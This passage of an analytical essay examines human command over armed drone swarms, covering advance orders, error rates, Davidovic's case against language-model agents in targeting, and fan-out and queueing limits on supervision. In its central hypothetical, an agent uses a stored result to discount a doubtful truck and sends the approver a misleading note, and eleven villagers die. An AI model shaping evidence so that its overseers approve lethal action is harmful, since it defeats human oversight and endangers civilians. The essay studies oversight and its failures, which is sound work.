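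How well the order works also depends on the traffic. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, such as tractors with trailers, for armour. If thirty civilian and ten armoured vehicles cross during the three hours, the software will flag, on average, 9.5 armoured vehicles and 0.6 civilian ones, so about 6 per cent of the flagged vehicles will be civilian. Without the stop conditions, the four permitted attacks would hit an average of 0.24 civilian vehicles a night.

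If only one armoured vehicle comes, the software flags 0.95 armoured vehicles on average and still 0.6 civilian ones, so 39 per cent of the flagged vehicles are now civilian. The limit of four attacks hardly ever applies, so the average number of civilian vehicles attacked rises to nearly 0.6 a night. The order and the software are the same on both nights, but the quiet night is more than twice as dangerous for the villagers. A commander who knows the software's error rates but has no idea of the traffic doesn't understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

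The commander could reduce the danger by requiring the drones to request approval before attacking until a person has confirmed one armoured vehicle. If vehicles arrive in random order, this would prevent roughly half of the wrong attacks on the quiet night. On the busy night it would usually require only one approval. But if the enemy jammed the link before the first tank arrived, the drones could not attack at all.

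### Software as a subordinate

Officers already give orders to people they can't watch, and meaningful human command extends this practice to machines. In 2020 the security scholar Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command can apply to armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues revised his conclusions.

| Principle | Bunker's verdict | Verdict of Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
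| Accepting risk | Applies | Applies |
| Commander's intent | Applies in part | Applies |
| Mission orders | Applies in part | Applies |
| Disciplined initiative | Applies in part | Applies within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Applies in part | Applies, in the sense of functional confidence |
| Mutual trust | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Both assessments rule out mutual trust. A commander can gain confidence in a machine by watching it perform, but the machine does not trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that one-way confidence may be enough in a case like the medical evacuation, provided the machine is reliable and people continue to oversee it.

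Hepworth and colleagues upgraded the four partial verdicts, citing recent advances in AI, their review of the research and the evacuation story. The story is poor evidence, since the vehicle understands its mission only because they wrote it that way. The research they review also gives little support to the verdict on shared understanding. Researchers use questionnaires to measure how well people understand machines, but according to Hepworth and colleagues, nobody has measured, formalised or even defined a machine's understanding in this setting. Their verdict on shared understanding is therefore closer to a design goal than a finding.

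A lieutenant who accepts a risk may die or face a court martial, and so has a strong reason to ask whether the odds are right. Risk acceptance seems the most natural decision to give to software, which can calculate odds quickly, but a drone has nothing at stake and so has no such reason to question them.

Neither column covers verification, which Australian doctrine treats as a separate principle. Hepworth and colleagues say computer scientists have verification methods but struggle to apply them to larger and more complex systems. A swarm of 40 drones is such a system, and its commander needs verification even more because mutual trust is missing.

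Comparing the machine to a subordinate can also mislead the people who work with it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might think it had bonded with the sergeant, like a military dog, when its algorithm was actually giving too much weight to familiar data. A commander who similarly thought of an orchestrator as loyal might check it less often.

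### Unlawful orders and orders that have lost their purpose

A lieutenant can refuse to fire on refugees, and a sergeant can ask why the platoon is still guarding a bridge that nobody needs. Bunker doubts that machines have a basis for such judgments. The Association of the United States Army's summary of his paper quotes him as writing that they lack morals and emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

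Supporters of advance orders can reply that soldiers sometimes obey unlawful orders too, and that software can block certain orders every time. A rules engine could reject any attack within 300 metres of the village, no matter who ordered it or how tired they were. But many unlawful orders don't break a numerical limit. If the commander told the system to treat every truck as military that night, the software might have no way to detect that this was false.

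Devitt proposes that lawyers and other experts examine the directive before anyone signs it, so they can object in time. Hepworth and colleagues propose giving the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the legal and ethical factors a commander must consider. Either measure could stop some bad orders. But flying all 40 drones with crews of the size used in Ukraine would take 120 to 240 people, many of whom could refuse a bad order. A commander with an orchestrator needs only a small staff, so fewer people could refuse.

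An order can also remain in force after its purpose has been met. Suppose the brigade gets clear at half past two but jamming keeps the news from the drones. They could go on attacking tanks until four, which might still be lawful but would no longer protect the withdrawal. A human crew might notice that the road behind them was empty and ask for new orders.

The commander could guard against this by making the permission expire every 30 minutes unless somebody renewed it. The attacks would then end by three. But the enemy could also end them on any other night by jamming the link for half an hour, so the commander would lose much of the protection against jamming that made advance orders attractive.

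### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose a tracked armoured ambulance crosses the ford with mud over the red cross on its side. The law protects it, but it matches the commander's list of vehicle types. A gunner might wonder why it was driving alone with its lights on. The drones would hold back only if somebody had thought of armoured ambulances when writing the order or training the software.

Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat full of civilians if doing so would reveal the vessel's position. The commander's order has to cover this choice too, because the commander is responsible for what the machine fails to do as well as for what it does.

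Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody can predict everything an autonomous machine will do. They propose setting constraints and preferences to guide its choices, and training commanders with the machines until the commanders know the machines' limits. This may work well for a fallen tree, because the vehicle can measure the delay in minutes, but it works less well for the ambulance, because the software would first have to recognise that something was wrong.

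Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, want human authority to continue after launch. Their proposal, described in the abstract of *Synthesized Command & Control*, would build the commander's intent and limits into the software and apply them continuously. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they add checkpoints where the machine must wait for a person once events pass a set level of escalation. They also call for outputs that people can interpret and logs that auditors can inspect. Commanders would allow less autonomy when risk was high.

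Those checkpoints bring back the approval gate. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an earlier paper on the model, would even require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets, while giving software more freedom to sort intelligence. Annett and Giordano seem to want to keep the gate but think it fails unless people also govern the steps before it. They were still developing the model in *AI Versus AI* in August 2026. So far the model is a set of principles, and they report no trial in which it caught a case like the ambulance.

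Annett and Giordano also warn that moving decisions to an earlier stage makes it harder to say who was responsible for an outcome. *Losing the Loop* describes five levels of autonomy, from software that only assists a person to systems that adapt and act by themselves. According to the first part of the essay, authority at the higher levels spreads across designers, commanders and operators. The river order belongs roughly at the fourth level, where a machine selects and acts within a defined mission and people exercise authority through design and authorisation. The commander who signs that order may never have met the engineer who decided how the software distinguishes a tank from an armoured ambulance.

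## The case against language-model agents between commander and swarm

The commander who signs the river order could, in principle, find the engineer who decided how the software distinguishes a tank from an ambulance. If a language-model agent runs the swarm, there may be no such engineer, because the agent can set that distinction itself during the night, based on whatever it has read and stored. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that if armies let such agents combine sensor data or manage a battle in lethal operations, they cannot keep real human judgment over whom they attack.

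The argument covers only the use of language-model agents between commander and swarm. Such an agent combines a language model with a memory and tools such as databases and sensors. It plans, acts and checks the results, repeating until it reaches the goal. Davidovic admits it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. Anduril's Lattice, which merges data from thousands of sensors into one picture, uses AI, but there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

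Davidovic also suggests that plain-language orders to many vehicles may be possible only with agents. That inference is weaker, because a design like GURU uses a language model to translate the order and fixed rules to check what follows. Most of the argument against agents would not apply to such a design.

### What an agent takes over

Programmers had to set the goals of older systems in advance. An operator could set an alarm for anything that crossed a line, but a commander could not tell the system halfway through the night that one of the trucks might hold a hostage and ask it which one. A language-model agent could search every camera's records for a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. Davidovic traces this advantage to four features and argues that each one moves a decision from a person to the system.

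| Feature | What an agent could do at the river | What a person no longer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another drone for a closer look, or go ahead without one | When the evidence is good enough, and when to ask the commander |
| Interpretation | Compare a video of four trucks with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel | Which source to believe, and what a mismatch means |
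| Forming sub-goals | Split "stop military vehicles" into searching, tracking and blocking, and reorder these when a new vehicle appears | What the order means once conditions change |
| Changing memory | Treat a quiet road as dangerous because a similar pattern came before an ambush | Which past events matter now |

Davidovic describes the authority that shifts to the agent as normative and epistemic. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority, as she uses the term, is the right and duty to form sound beliefs on which to base those choices. An agent that accepts a lower confidence score for a truck takes over some of both, because it decides what the force believes about the truck and how much risk the force will impose on the people inside.

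The next premise is that combining data and analysing intelligence largely determine which target a force attacks. Davidovic concludes that if agents do this work, human judgment no longer explains why the drones hit one target and not another.

### The minimum test

People want human judgment in war for different reasons, including safety, dignity, stable institutions and having someone to hold responsible, and they disagree about where it belongs. Davidovic therefore looks for a minimum requirement they could all accept. Her requirement is that human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of the outcome. She uses "explanation" in the everyday sense of what people would mention first if asked why things turned out as they did.

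It is not enough that the attack depended on a person, because it depended on the mechanic who charged the battery as well as on the officer who taps "yes".

The test is less strict than Asaro's rule because it does not require a decision on each attack. Under the advance order, a strike on a tank could pass if the commander's choice of area, hours and vehicle types was the main reason for the strike.

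### The same truck, with rules and with an agent

In the case of the truck that crossed at 2:40 with eleven people in the back, the commander could have added to the order, "Get a thermal picture of anything doubtful before you ask me to approve an attack."

With a rule-based orchestrator, a staff officer defines "doubtful" in numbers beforehand. The recognition software scores how likely each vehicle is to be military, out of 100, and a score between 50 and 80 counts as doubtful. Shade from the trees lowers this truck's score to 72, so the orchestrator sends the thermal camera. The commander sees the passengers and refuses the attack. Nobody can fully explain why the truck scored 72, but people decided what should happen at that score, and their decisions explain why the villagers survived.

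An agent receives the same sentence. At a quarter past one, shade had lowered another truck's score, but the thermal camera then showed armed soldiers, and the agent stored that result. Because of that result, at twenty to three it treats a score of 72 in the shade as equal to 85 in the open. It does not class the new truck as doubtful, so it does not move the thermal camera to check. The commander gets a picture of a dark shape with a canvas back, along with a fluent note identifying it as an army truck, and approves.

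The approval gate worked, and the commander could have asked for a second look, but nobody had decided how much a finding about one truck should count as evidence about the next. Anyone investigating why the drones killed eleven villagers would start with the shade and the stored result.

Passing the test does not make a system safer. If the truck had crossed in the open and scored 85, the fixed rule would also have skipped the thermal picture. The villagers might then have died because a staff officer judged poorly in choosing 80 as the cut-off. Over a year the agent might make fewer such mistakes, and if so, someone who wants human judgment only because it protects civilians should prefer the agent.

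A rule-based system does not automatically pass either. If 80 was the factory setting and nobody in the battalion knew about it, the commander's judgment explains little. The two o'clock drone swap, when a battery forecast changed *w*, involved no language model. The river cases suggest that agents differ from earlier military AI in degree, although Davidovic calls them "categorically different" in a summary of the paper.

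Davidovic also goes too far in writing that to displace a person in this way "just is" to make their judgment insignificant. That is true if the agent takes over every decision, but it may take over only some. The commander still chose the bank, the hours and the 300-metre limit. Those choices explain why the drones attacked a truck by the ford and left the village alone, but not why they attacked that truck instead of the next one.

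### Judgment in design and testing

A critic could say that engineers and testers exercise human judgment before anyone uses the agent, and that many policymakers already accept judgment at that stage. Davidovic replies that the agent's sub-goals and memory also affect the outcome, so the developers' and commander's intent together may not explain what the agent did.

Research on testing largely supports this reply. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agents weaken all eight. One assumption is that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. In their naval example, an agent passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next, with its own inferences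 mixed with the observations. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test, although the agent may no longer behave as it did when tested. The stored result about shade would have the same effect at the river. Richard and colleagues reason from documents and did not test any agents, so they cannot say how large such changes are.

They also think testers could support narrower claims, if the methods mature. For example, a separate checker can block a forbidden action at the moment the model's output becomes a command. This answers part of Davidovic's case. She says that even if the code states when to ask a person, a language model will have to interpret it. But engineers can build a lock that releases a weapon only when it receives the commander's authorization code, which leaves the model nothing to interpret. They can therefore make sure that the agent asks before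 an attack, but it is much harder to make sure that it brings the right evidence, and the reply succeeds on that point.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Davidovic. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) comes close by defending weapons that no person can supervise after launch. Wood argues that such a weapon extends people's will and is under their control if they understand it and choose its sensors, its targets, and where and when to use it, just as someone controls a room's temperature by setting a thermostat.

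But Wood rules out systems that learn in the field. An agent's memory may leave the underlying model unchanged, but a stored result about shade still alters how the agent treats the next truck. Wood's exclusion would probably cover this kind of learning too, so the two philosophers would agree about agents whose memory changes.

### A person who watches

Davidovic accepts that true oversight would satisfy at least some people who insist on human judgment. She denies that it is possible in real time, because an agent makes too many small decisions about too much data. Another program would have to monitor the agent and interpret what the agent was doing.

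Whether this factual claim holds depends on scale. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the Maven system and a data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks". Even over ten weeks, that would be more than 180 a day. But whole staffs shared that work, and the figure doesn't show that language-model agents did any of it. At the river, where twelve trucks cross in a night, one person could ask about each truck but would still be unlikely to notice that the agent had discounted a single sensor reading.

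Davidovic's second reply does not depend on speed. People who supervise an agent judge whether it is performing as expected, which is different from judging whether a truck is a lawful target. Even a perfect monitoring program would not remove that difference.

### A person who decides at the end

The Pentagon answers that a commander always makes the final decision. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and human judgment stays "at the center of every targeting decision".

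Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers and charges an innocent person in good faith, but the main explanation for the error is the officer's omission.

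Ingvild Bode (2026) similarly told a UN meeting in June that giving people the final say over targets does not guarantee that they exercise judgment. Wood regards software that recommends targets as a typical case of "will-offloading", in which people hand their own decision to a machine. This can happen even when they approve every strike, because the recommendation comes first and shapes how they think about everything after it.

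The comparison shows only that a final decision by a person is not always enough. A police officer who hands over the complete file leaves the prosecutor with a real decision, even though the officer gathered everything in it. Davidovic does not try to measure how often an agent would leave out something that mattered.

Refusals also differ from approvals. If the commander sees eleven people and stops the attack, that refusal is the first explanation anyone would give for their survival. The villagers are therefore in more danger when the commander sees a truck but lacks evidence about it than when the truck never appears on the screen, as with the nine trucks that the orchestrator left out and that drove on unharmed.

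*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a more general paper on language models, rejects talk of machine agency. It describes agents as carrying out delegated human agency and holds that accountability "does not migrate" to them. Davidovic could accept this and still make her argument. Under its own rules, an army can hold the river commander accountable for the eleven deaths, but the commander would then be answering for deaths that the stored result about shade mostly explains.

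### What agents can offer a commander

Human staff also choose what a commander sees, and they get tired overnight. Defenders of agents describe them as staff officers, not commanders. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team that tests such tools, wants software to prepare options "like any good staff officer" and give the right commander a "menu of decisions", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). Davidovic objects that whoever prepares the options has already made much of the decision.

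The Air Force's experiments give defenders some support. In the first, in 2025, the machines made about as many errors as people, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best system's plans in the third experiment were workable, compared with 48 per cent of those that people took about 19 minutes to write. This compares the best machine with typical human performance, in a simulation where people had to add the weather by hand. Organisers saw no hallucinations in the third experiment, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. The results are decent evidence that software can draft plans quickly, but they provide little evidence about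 whether an agent would notice villagers under a canvas.

An agent's memory could also save those villagers. If a drone had seen the farmer's family climb into the truck at midnight, an agent could connect that sighting with the truck at the ford, even if an exhausted lieutenant had forgotten it.

Plain language can also give the commander more influence. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, imagines an agent called "Niner+" for a battlegroup commander and contrasts agents that understand ordinary language with older software with rigid menus. At the river, the commander could say, "Leave the white van alone, it's the doctor." A menu would probably have no option for that order, and if the van got through, it would clearly be because of the commander's judgment.

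The commander could also ask the agent why it classified a truck as military, learn about the shade, and correct it. This works only if the commander thinks to ask and the answer reflects what the agent actually did. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on software too much. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an essay from INSS at the US National Defense University, adds that tracing a recommendation to its sources does not justify acting on it, because "data citation is not moral reasoning".

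### A ban and four other remedies

In the paper's summary, Davidovic calls a ban on agents for these tasks the "logical implication" of the argument. The paper itself leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world, but rejects it as unrealistic because companies are already building and selling such agents and other industries use them widely. Civilian use alone is a weak reason to reject a ban, since governments ban chlorine as a weapon even though industry uses it.

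In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), the engineer Mary Cummings calls for a prohibition until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Better models could meet that condition, but they would not resolve Davidovic's objection, because even a very reliable agent would still choose what evidence the commander sees.

Davidovic proposes four steps instead of a ban:

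- Armies should stop relying on human judgment as a central safeguard in places where it cannot work, because it becomes "window dressing" and distracts from better protections.
- Testers need new methods, including deliberate attempts to make agents fail and trials with people and machines together.
- Developers should build in technical checks, including parts of the orchestrator that no language model interprets. Another is "counterfactual real-time processing", which could mean running the truck's case again without the stored result about shade to see whether the agent would then ask for a thermal picture.
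- Governments should limit how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on why they wanted that judgment in the first place.

A defence ministry could misuse the first proposal as a reason to remove approval gates. Davidovic does not argue for removing them. She accepts that human judgment can reduce the danger when recognition software picks targets for one-way attack drones, and the commander with the thermal picture is exercising that judgment. But it would be a mistake to count this check as control over everything the agent did earlier.

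The third proposal fits poorly with her claim that the risk probably cannot be mitigated. Suppose a staff officer sets a rule that no drone may attack a truck without a thermal picture, and the agent cannot override it. A human decision would then explain why the villagers survived, even though an agent was running the swarm. The agent would lose some of the initiative that made it attractive, because it would have to send the thermal camera to every suspect truck, however low the batteries were.

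## How many drones one person can supervise

If every suspect truck at the river needs a thermal picture, one commander with 40 drones has to look at all the pictures. Under all the main views on where judgment belongs, a person has to approve attacks, answer when the drones ask for a decision under an advance order, or check what an agent has done. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise at once without losing performance. Published figures range from a handful to 200, largely because researchers have measured different jobs.

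### Fan-out

The usual measure comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They start with how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, which they call neglect time. They compare this with the effort, roughly the time, that a person needs to get the robot working properly again. The formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

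If a drone at the ford can search by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the commander's attention, the fan-out is 120/15 + 1 = 9. Giving nine drones 15 seconds each takes the commander 135 seconds, and by then the first one needs attention again.

This leaves no slack, and the inputs are less reliable than they look. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower. They also expect the effort per robot to rise as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, explain why by splitting interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Checking takes longer with every robot added. In their experience, giving the command takes a small part of the total, so an orchestrator that takes spoken orders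 may save less time than its makers hope.

Olsen and Wood at first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck. The results were too high, because real users saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot and gave it shorter tasks. They switched to activity time, the time a robot makes progress between commands, and divided that by interaction time. The estimate for the ford drones is still 9 if each drone keeps searching while the commander deals with it, but 8 if it stops and hovers.

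In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. The overestimate grew as the gap widened between the robot's ability and the supervisor's estimate of it. A nervous commander who checks each drone every 45 seconds has a fan-out of 4, rather than 9, with the same drones.

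### Drones that wait for attention

The original formula also assumes that a person attends to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each ford drone waits 15 seconds before the commander turns to it, the fan-out falls from 9 to 120/30 + 1 = 5. A drone may wait because the commander is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

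Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. On average, the drones spent 35 seconds waiting in a queue for the person's attention and 264 seconds waiting because the person had not realised that a drone needed help. Some people forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area.

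They also compared four levels of automation, with three people at each. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired weapons automatically once the rules of engagement allowed it, and the person had 30 seconds to veto each action. Even then, including waiting time in the calculation cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 per cent. The largest cut, 67 per cent, came at the next level down, where the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. People became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Three people per level is too few to rank the designs, but the results suggest that software meant to free up a person's attention can occupy it instead.

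### An approval queue at the river

Suppose the 40 drones need the commander's approval to move the thermal camera, follow a vehicle out of the search area or leave a post unwatched, as well as to attack. Each drone sends one request every 20 minutes on average, so the commander receives two a minute. A decision takes 20 seconds on average, so the commander can handle three a minute.

A commander who can answer three requests a minute when an average of two arrive will still fall behind at times, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Sometimes four come at once, and the commander can't use an earlier quiet minute to answer them. Engineers have modelled supervisors as queues, for example in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. In the simplest such model, the average time from request to decision is 1 divided by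 the difference between the two rates, which is 1/(3 − 2), or one minute. The share of requests that take longer than *t* minutes is e^(−(3 − 2)*t*), or about 14 per cent for two minutes.

| Drones | Requests a minute | Share of time the commander is busy | Average time to a decision | Over 90 seconds | Over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 33% | 30 seconds | 5% | 2% |
| 40 | 2 | 67% | 1 minute | 22% | 14% |
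| 54 | 2.7 | 90% | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 64% | 55% |
| 60 | 3 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The 90-second column matches the time the truck at the ford took to reach the wood. If the battalion had 14 more drones, the commander would be too late for most trucks like it.

The model assumes one commander who takes requests in order, never rests and never drops one. It also assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that decision times vary widely around the average (in an exponential distribution). If every decision took exactly 20 seconds, the average time from request to decision with 40 drones would be 40 seconds instead of a minute. The model's drones send requests at the same rate however long the queue gets, which exaggerates the longest delays. The results are long-run averages, so a commander who starts at one o'clock with no backlog would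 have shorter delays for a while, particularly in the 54-drone case. Convoys would have longer delays than the model predicts, because trucks that arrive together send their requests together.

The original fan-out formula allows 1,200/20 + 1 = 61 drones here, which is more than the commander can keep up with. With 30 drones, requests wait an average of 20 seconds for the commander, and including that wait in the extended formula gives 1,200/(20 + 20) + 1 = 31. The queue calculation and the extended formula therefore agree at about 30 drones, half the original figure. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard the limit is 42 drones, and the battalion is close to it.

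A commander who takes more care over each decision also lengthens the queue. With 40 drones, spending 25 seconds on each decision instead of 20 would raise the average time to a decision from one minute to two and a half.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested large swarms at army training sites built to look like towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the last of its six field exercises, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

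Two commanders took turns running a mixed swarm of small ground robots and drones. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked above a miniature model of the town, and could not see the vehicles directly. Half the shifts combined real and simulated vehicles. On 16 November, for example, the team had 91 real vehicles ready and later added 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the first 35 minutes.

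The researchers collected data on 12 shifts. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes the commander also rated workload, stress and fatigue aloud. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 per cent) were in the overload range.

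The overload was spread very unevenly. On 16 November important visitors came to watch, and the team launched everything it could. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the scores showed overload, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander's orders were not getting through. The team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles by then, so the size of the swarm can't explain it.

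One commander described being "red lined" when it was no longer safe to let the software choose vehicles. During a test with simulated drones, people were working among the real ones, and the software could not be relied on to keep the real ones on the ground. The commander had to select vehicles by hand, knowing that a mistake could hurt somebody. On another occasion, the commander described "flying blind" but still giving orders when the position reports were at least half a minute old.

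Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so an ordinary officer would probably find the work harder. They also had considerable help from people who set up the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for safety and sometimes told the commander which building to search. Visual workload, probably the heaviest part of the job, was not measured because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers instead used average values from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress seems to have pushed some of the other workload readings too high.

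The exercise involved no real decision to kill. Printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot "neutralised" an enemy by sending a Bluetooth signal from close by. The software read the number on each tag and looked up what it meant, so nobody had to work out whether a tag stood for a soldier or a farmer. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could raise the workload, and that even a few live video feeds would raise it. Earlier exercises had tried video, but the pictures were poor and the vehicles were often out of contact. The commander at the river spends most of the job looking at such pictures.

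The study is strong evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred robots around a town for two or three hours. It did not test whether that person could also judge what the robots find.

### Smaller numbers in recent experiments

People who have to follow individual drones can supervise far fewer. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a mixed-reality model of a building site and up to 15 simulated drones that inspected the buildings. The pilots kept track of the mission and its hazards with five to ten drones. With more than ten, they mostly waited for alerts and dealt with problems. The sample was small, and inspecting buildings is calmer work than watching a river crossing.

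An early version of their display zoomed in automatically on any drone the pilot selected. Pilots complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, so the researchers made the zoom gentler. The commander at the river faces the same trade-off with every truck, because zooming in far enough to see who is in the back means losing sight of the other 39 drones.

Changes in swarm size also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of the one that vanished. Accuracy fell when a clip had at least eight more drones than the previous one. After a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than the new number would normally cause. If 15 of the river drones regained contact at once after jamming, the commander might follow them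 less well for a while than if they had never lost contact.

Hunt and colleagues say that spotting a missing dot is a narrow test and that software could do it. They expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. They also consider it impractical to name one manageable swarm size, because the limit depends so much on the task.

The figure of 200 comes from simulations by Grosvenor and colleagues, in which a person would give the team goals, courses and limits "without requiring one human decision stream per aircraft". The researchers measured how the software performed, but not how a supervisor coped. In one comparison, further training raised the share of successful runs from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. The software balanced keeping aircraft apart against other objectives instead of treating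 it as a fixed rule. A supervisor who had set only goals and courses would have had no control over that trade-off.

### Ways to reduce the load

The OFFSET commanders could manage a hundred vehicles because they rarely directed them one at a time. They assigned a task, such as surveying a building, to a group, and the software picked suitable vehicles nearby. They also launched plans that the team had written and simulated beforehand. Adams compared this to a quarterback picking a play and making small adjustments, according to Oregon State University. The river commander could also prepare plans, such as one that pulls every drone back from the village.

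A prepared play saves work only as long as events fit it. The OFFSET commanders could not change a plan once it was running, so when the robots found something new, the commanders had to build new tasks by hand. One commander said that launching a plan took little effort but caused a lot of anxiety, since a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. If an order to a group contains a mistake, the whole group repeats it. Hunt and colleagues note that when a drone misbehaves, the operator often needs to look at that drone rather than at a summary of the swarm.

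In theory, adding a second supervisor for 54 drones cuts the average time to a decision from three minutes and 20 seconds to 25 seconds if both people take requests from one shared queue. If each person takes 27 drones and keeps a separate queue, the average is 36 seconds. The shared queue is faster, but it requires both people to understand the whole crossing.

On one shift, both OFFSET commanders worked at once and divided the town between them. One found the work easier and never reached overload, even though the team deployed its largest number of real vehicles that day. The other, whose workload nobody measured, found it harder, having to explain planned moves to a colleague and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. A battalion would also have to find another trained officer for the night, which would offset some of the reduction in staff that made the swarm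 attractive.

Better displays could shorten each decision. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want the software to show its reasons and how confident it is, and cite research in which this helped operators decide faster. Cutting the average decision from 20 seconds to 15 would reduce the delay with 54 drones to 46 seconds. The faster decisions would not be worth it if operators spent less time looking at the truck, since people under pressure already tend to accept a machine's output (automation bias).

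One way to reduce the commander's workload is to have the drones send requests only in doubtful cases. Suppose half of the requests are easy and take 10 seconds each, and the other half are doubtful and take 30. If the software settles the easy half, the commander of 54 drones gets half as many requests but still has three quarters of the work. The average time to a decision falls to about a minute and a half, compared with 36 seconds if the remaining requests took an average of 20 seconds. The commander also sees only hard cases all night, and depends on the software to identify them. If a truck full of villagers looked exactly like an army truck, the software would settle the case as an easy one and the commander would never see it.

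Under a veto system, drones don't wait for approval and go ahead unless someone stops them, but the commander still has to review each request. With 40 drones and 30 seconds to veto each action, a commander who took the requests in order would be too late to stop about 61 per cent of them. That may be fine for moving a camera, since a drone can fly back.

All these remedies except the second supervisor rely on working software and a working link. When either fails, the commander has to pick vehicles by hand, check old positions and ask colleagues what is going on. The OFFSET commanders struggled most in these conditions, and an enemy can create them by jamming the link.

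### Moving sixty drones and judging sixty trucks

On the visitors' day, one OFFSET commander issued a single task meant for nearly 60 vehicles. A river commander would need 20 minutes to judge 60 trucks at 20 seconds each. Software can divide an order to search a town among any number of robots, and a poor division usually wastes only time or battery power, but it can't divide the commander's judgment of a truck in the same way. In the demonstration where one operator sent 20 drones against four vehicles, the operator marked four targets and would have had to mark the same four with 200 drones.

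The work of supervising movement depends mostly on how many orders the commander gives and how often something breaks, while the work of judging attacks depends on how many possible targets appear and how close together they are. Twelve trucks in three hours is one every 15 minutes, which leaves the commander plenty of time for each. If five of them cross together in convoy, the commander, taking 20 seconds per truck, can judge four in 80 seconds, but the trucks will be in the wood before the fifth decision is made at 100 seconds. A second officer could take some of the five. More drones could bring more thermal cameras to the road, but somebody would still have to look at the extra pictures.

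## Whether approval under time pressure is a real decision

Suppose two officers, on different nights, each approve an attack on a canvas-backed truck at the river. One saw soldiers with rifles in the truck on the thermal camera. The other had no time to wait for the camera and relied on the software's label. In both cases the log records a request, an approval and a time. But if the truck had been full of villagers, only the officer who saw the thermal image would have refused.

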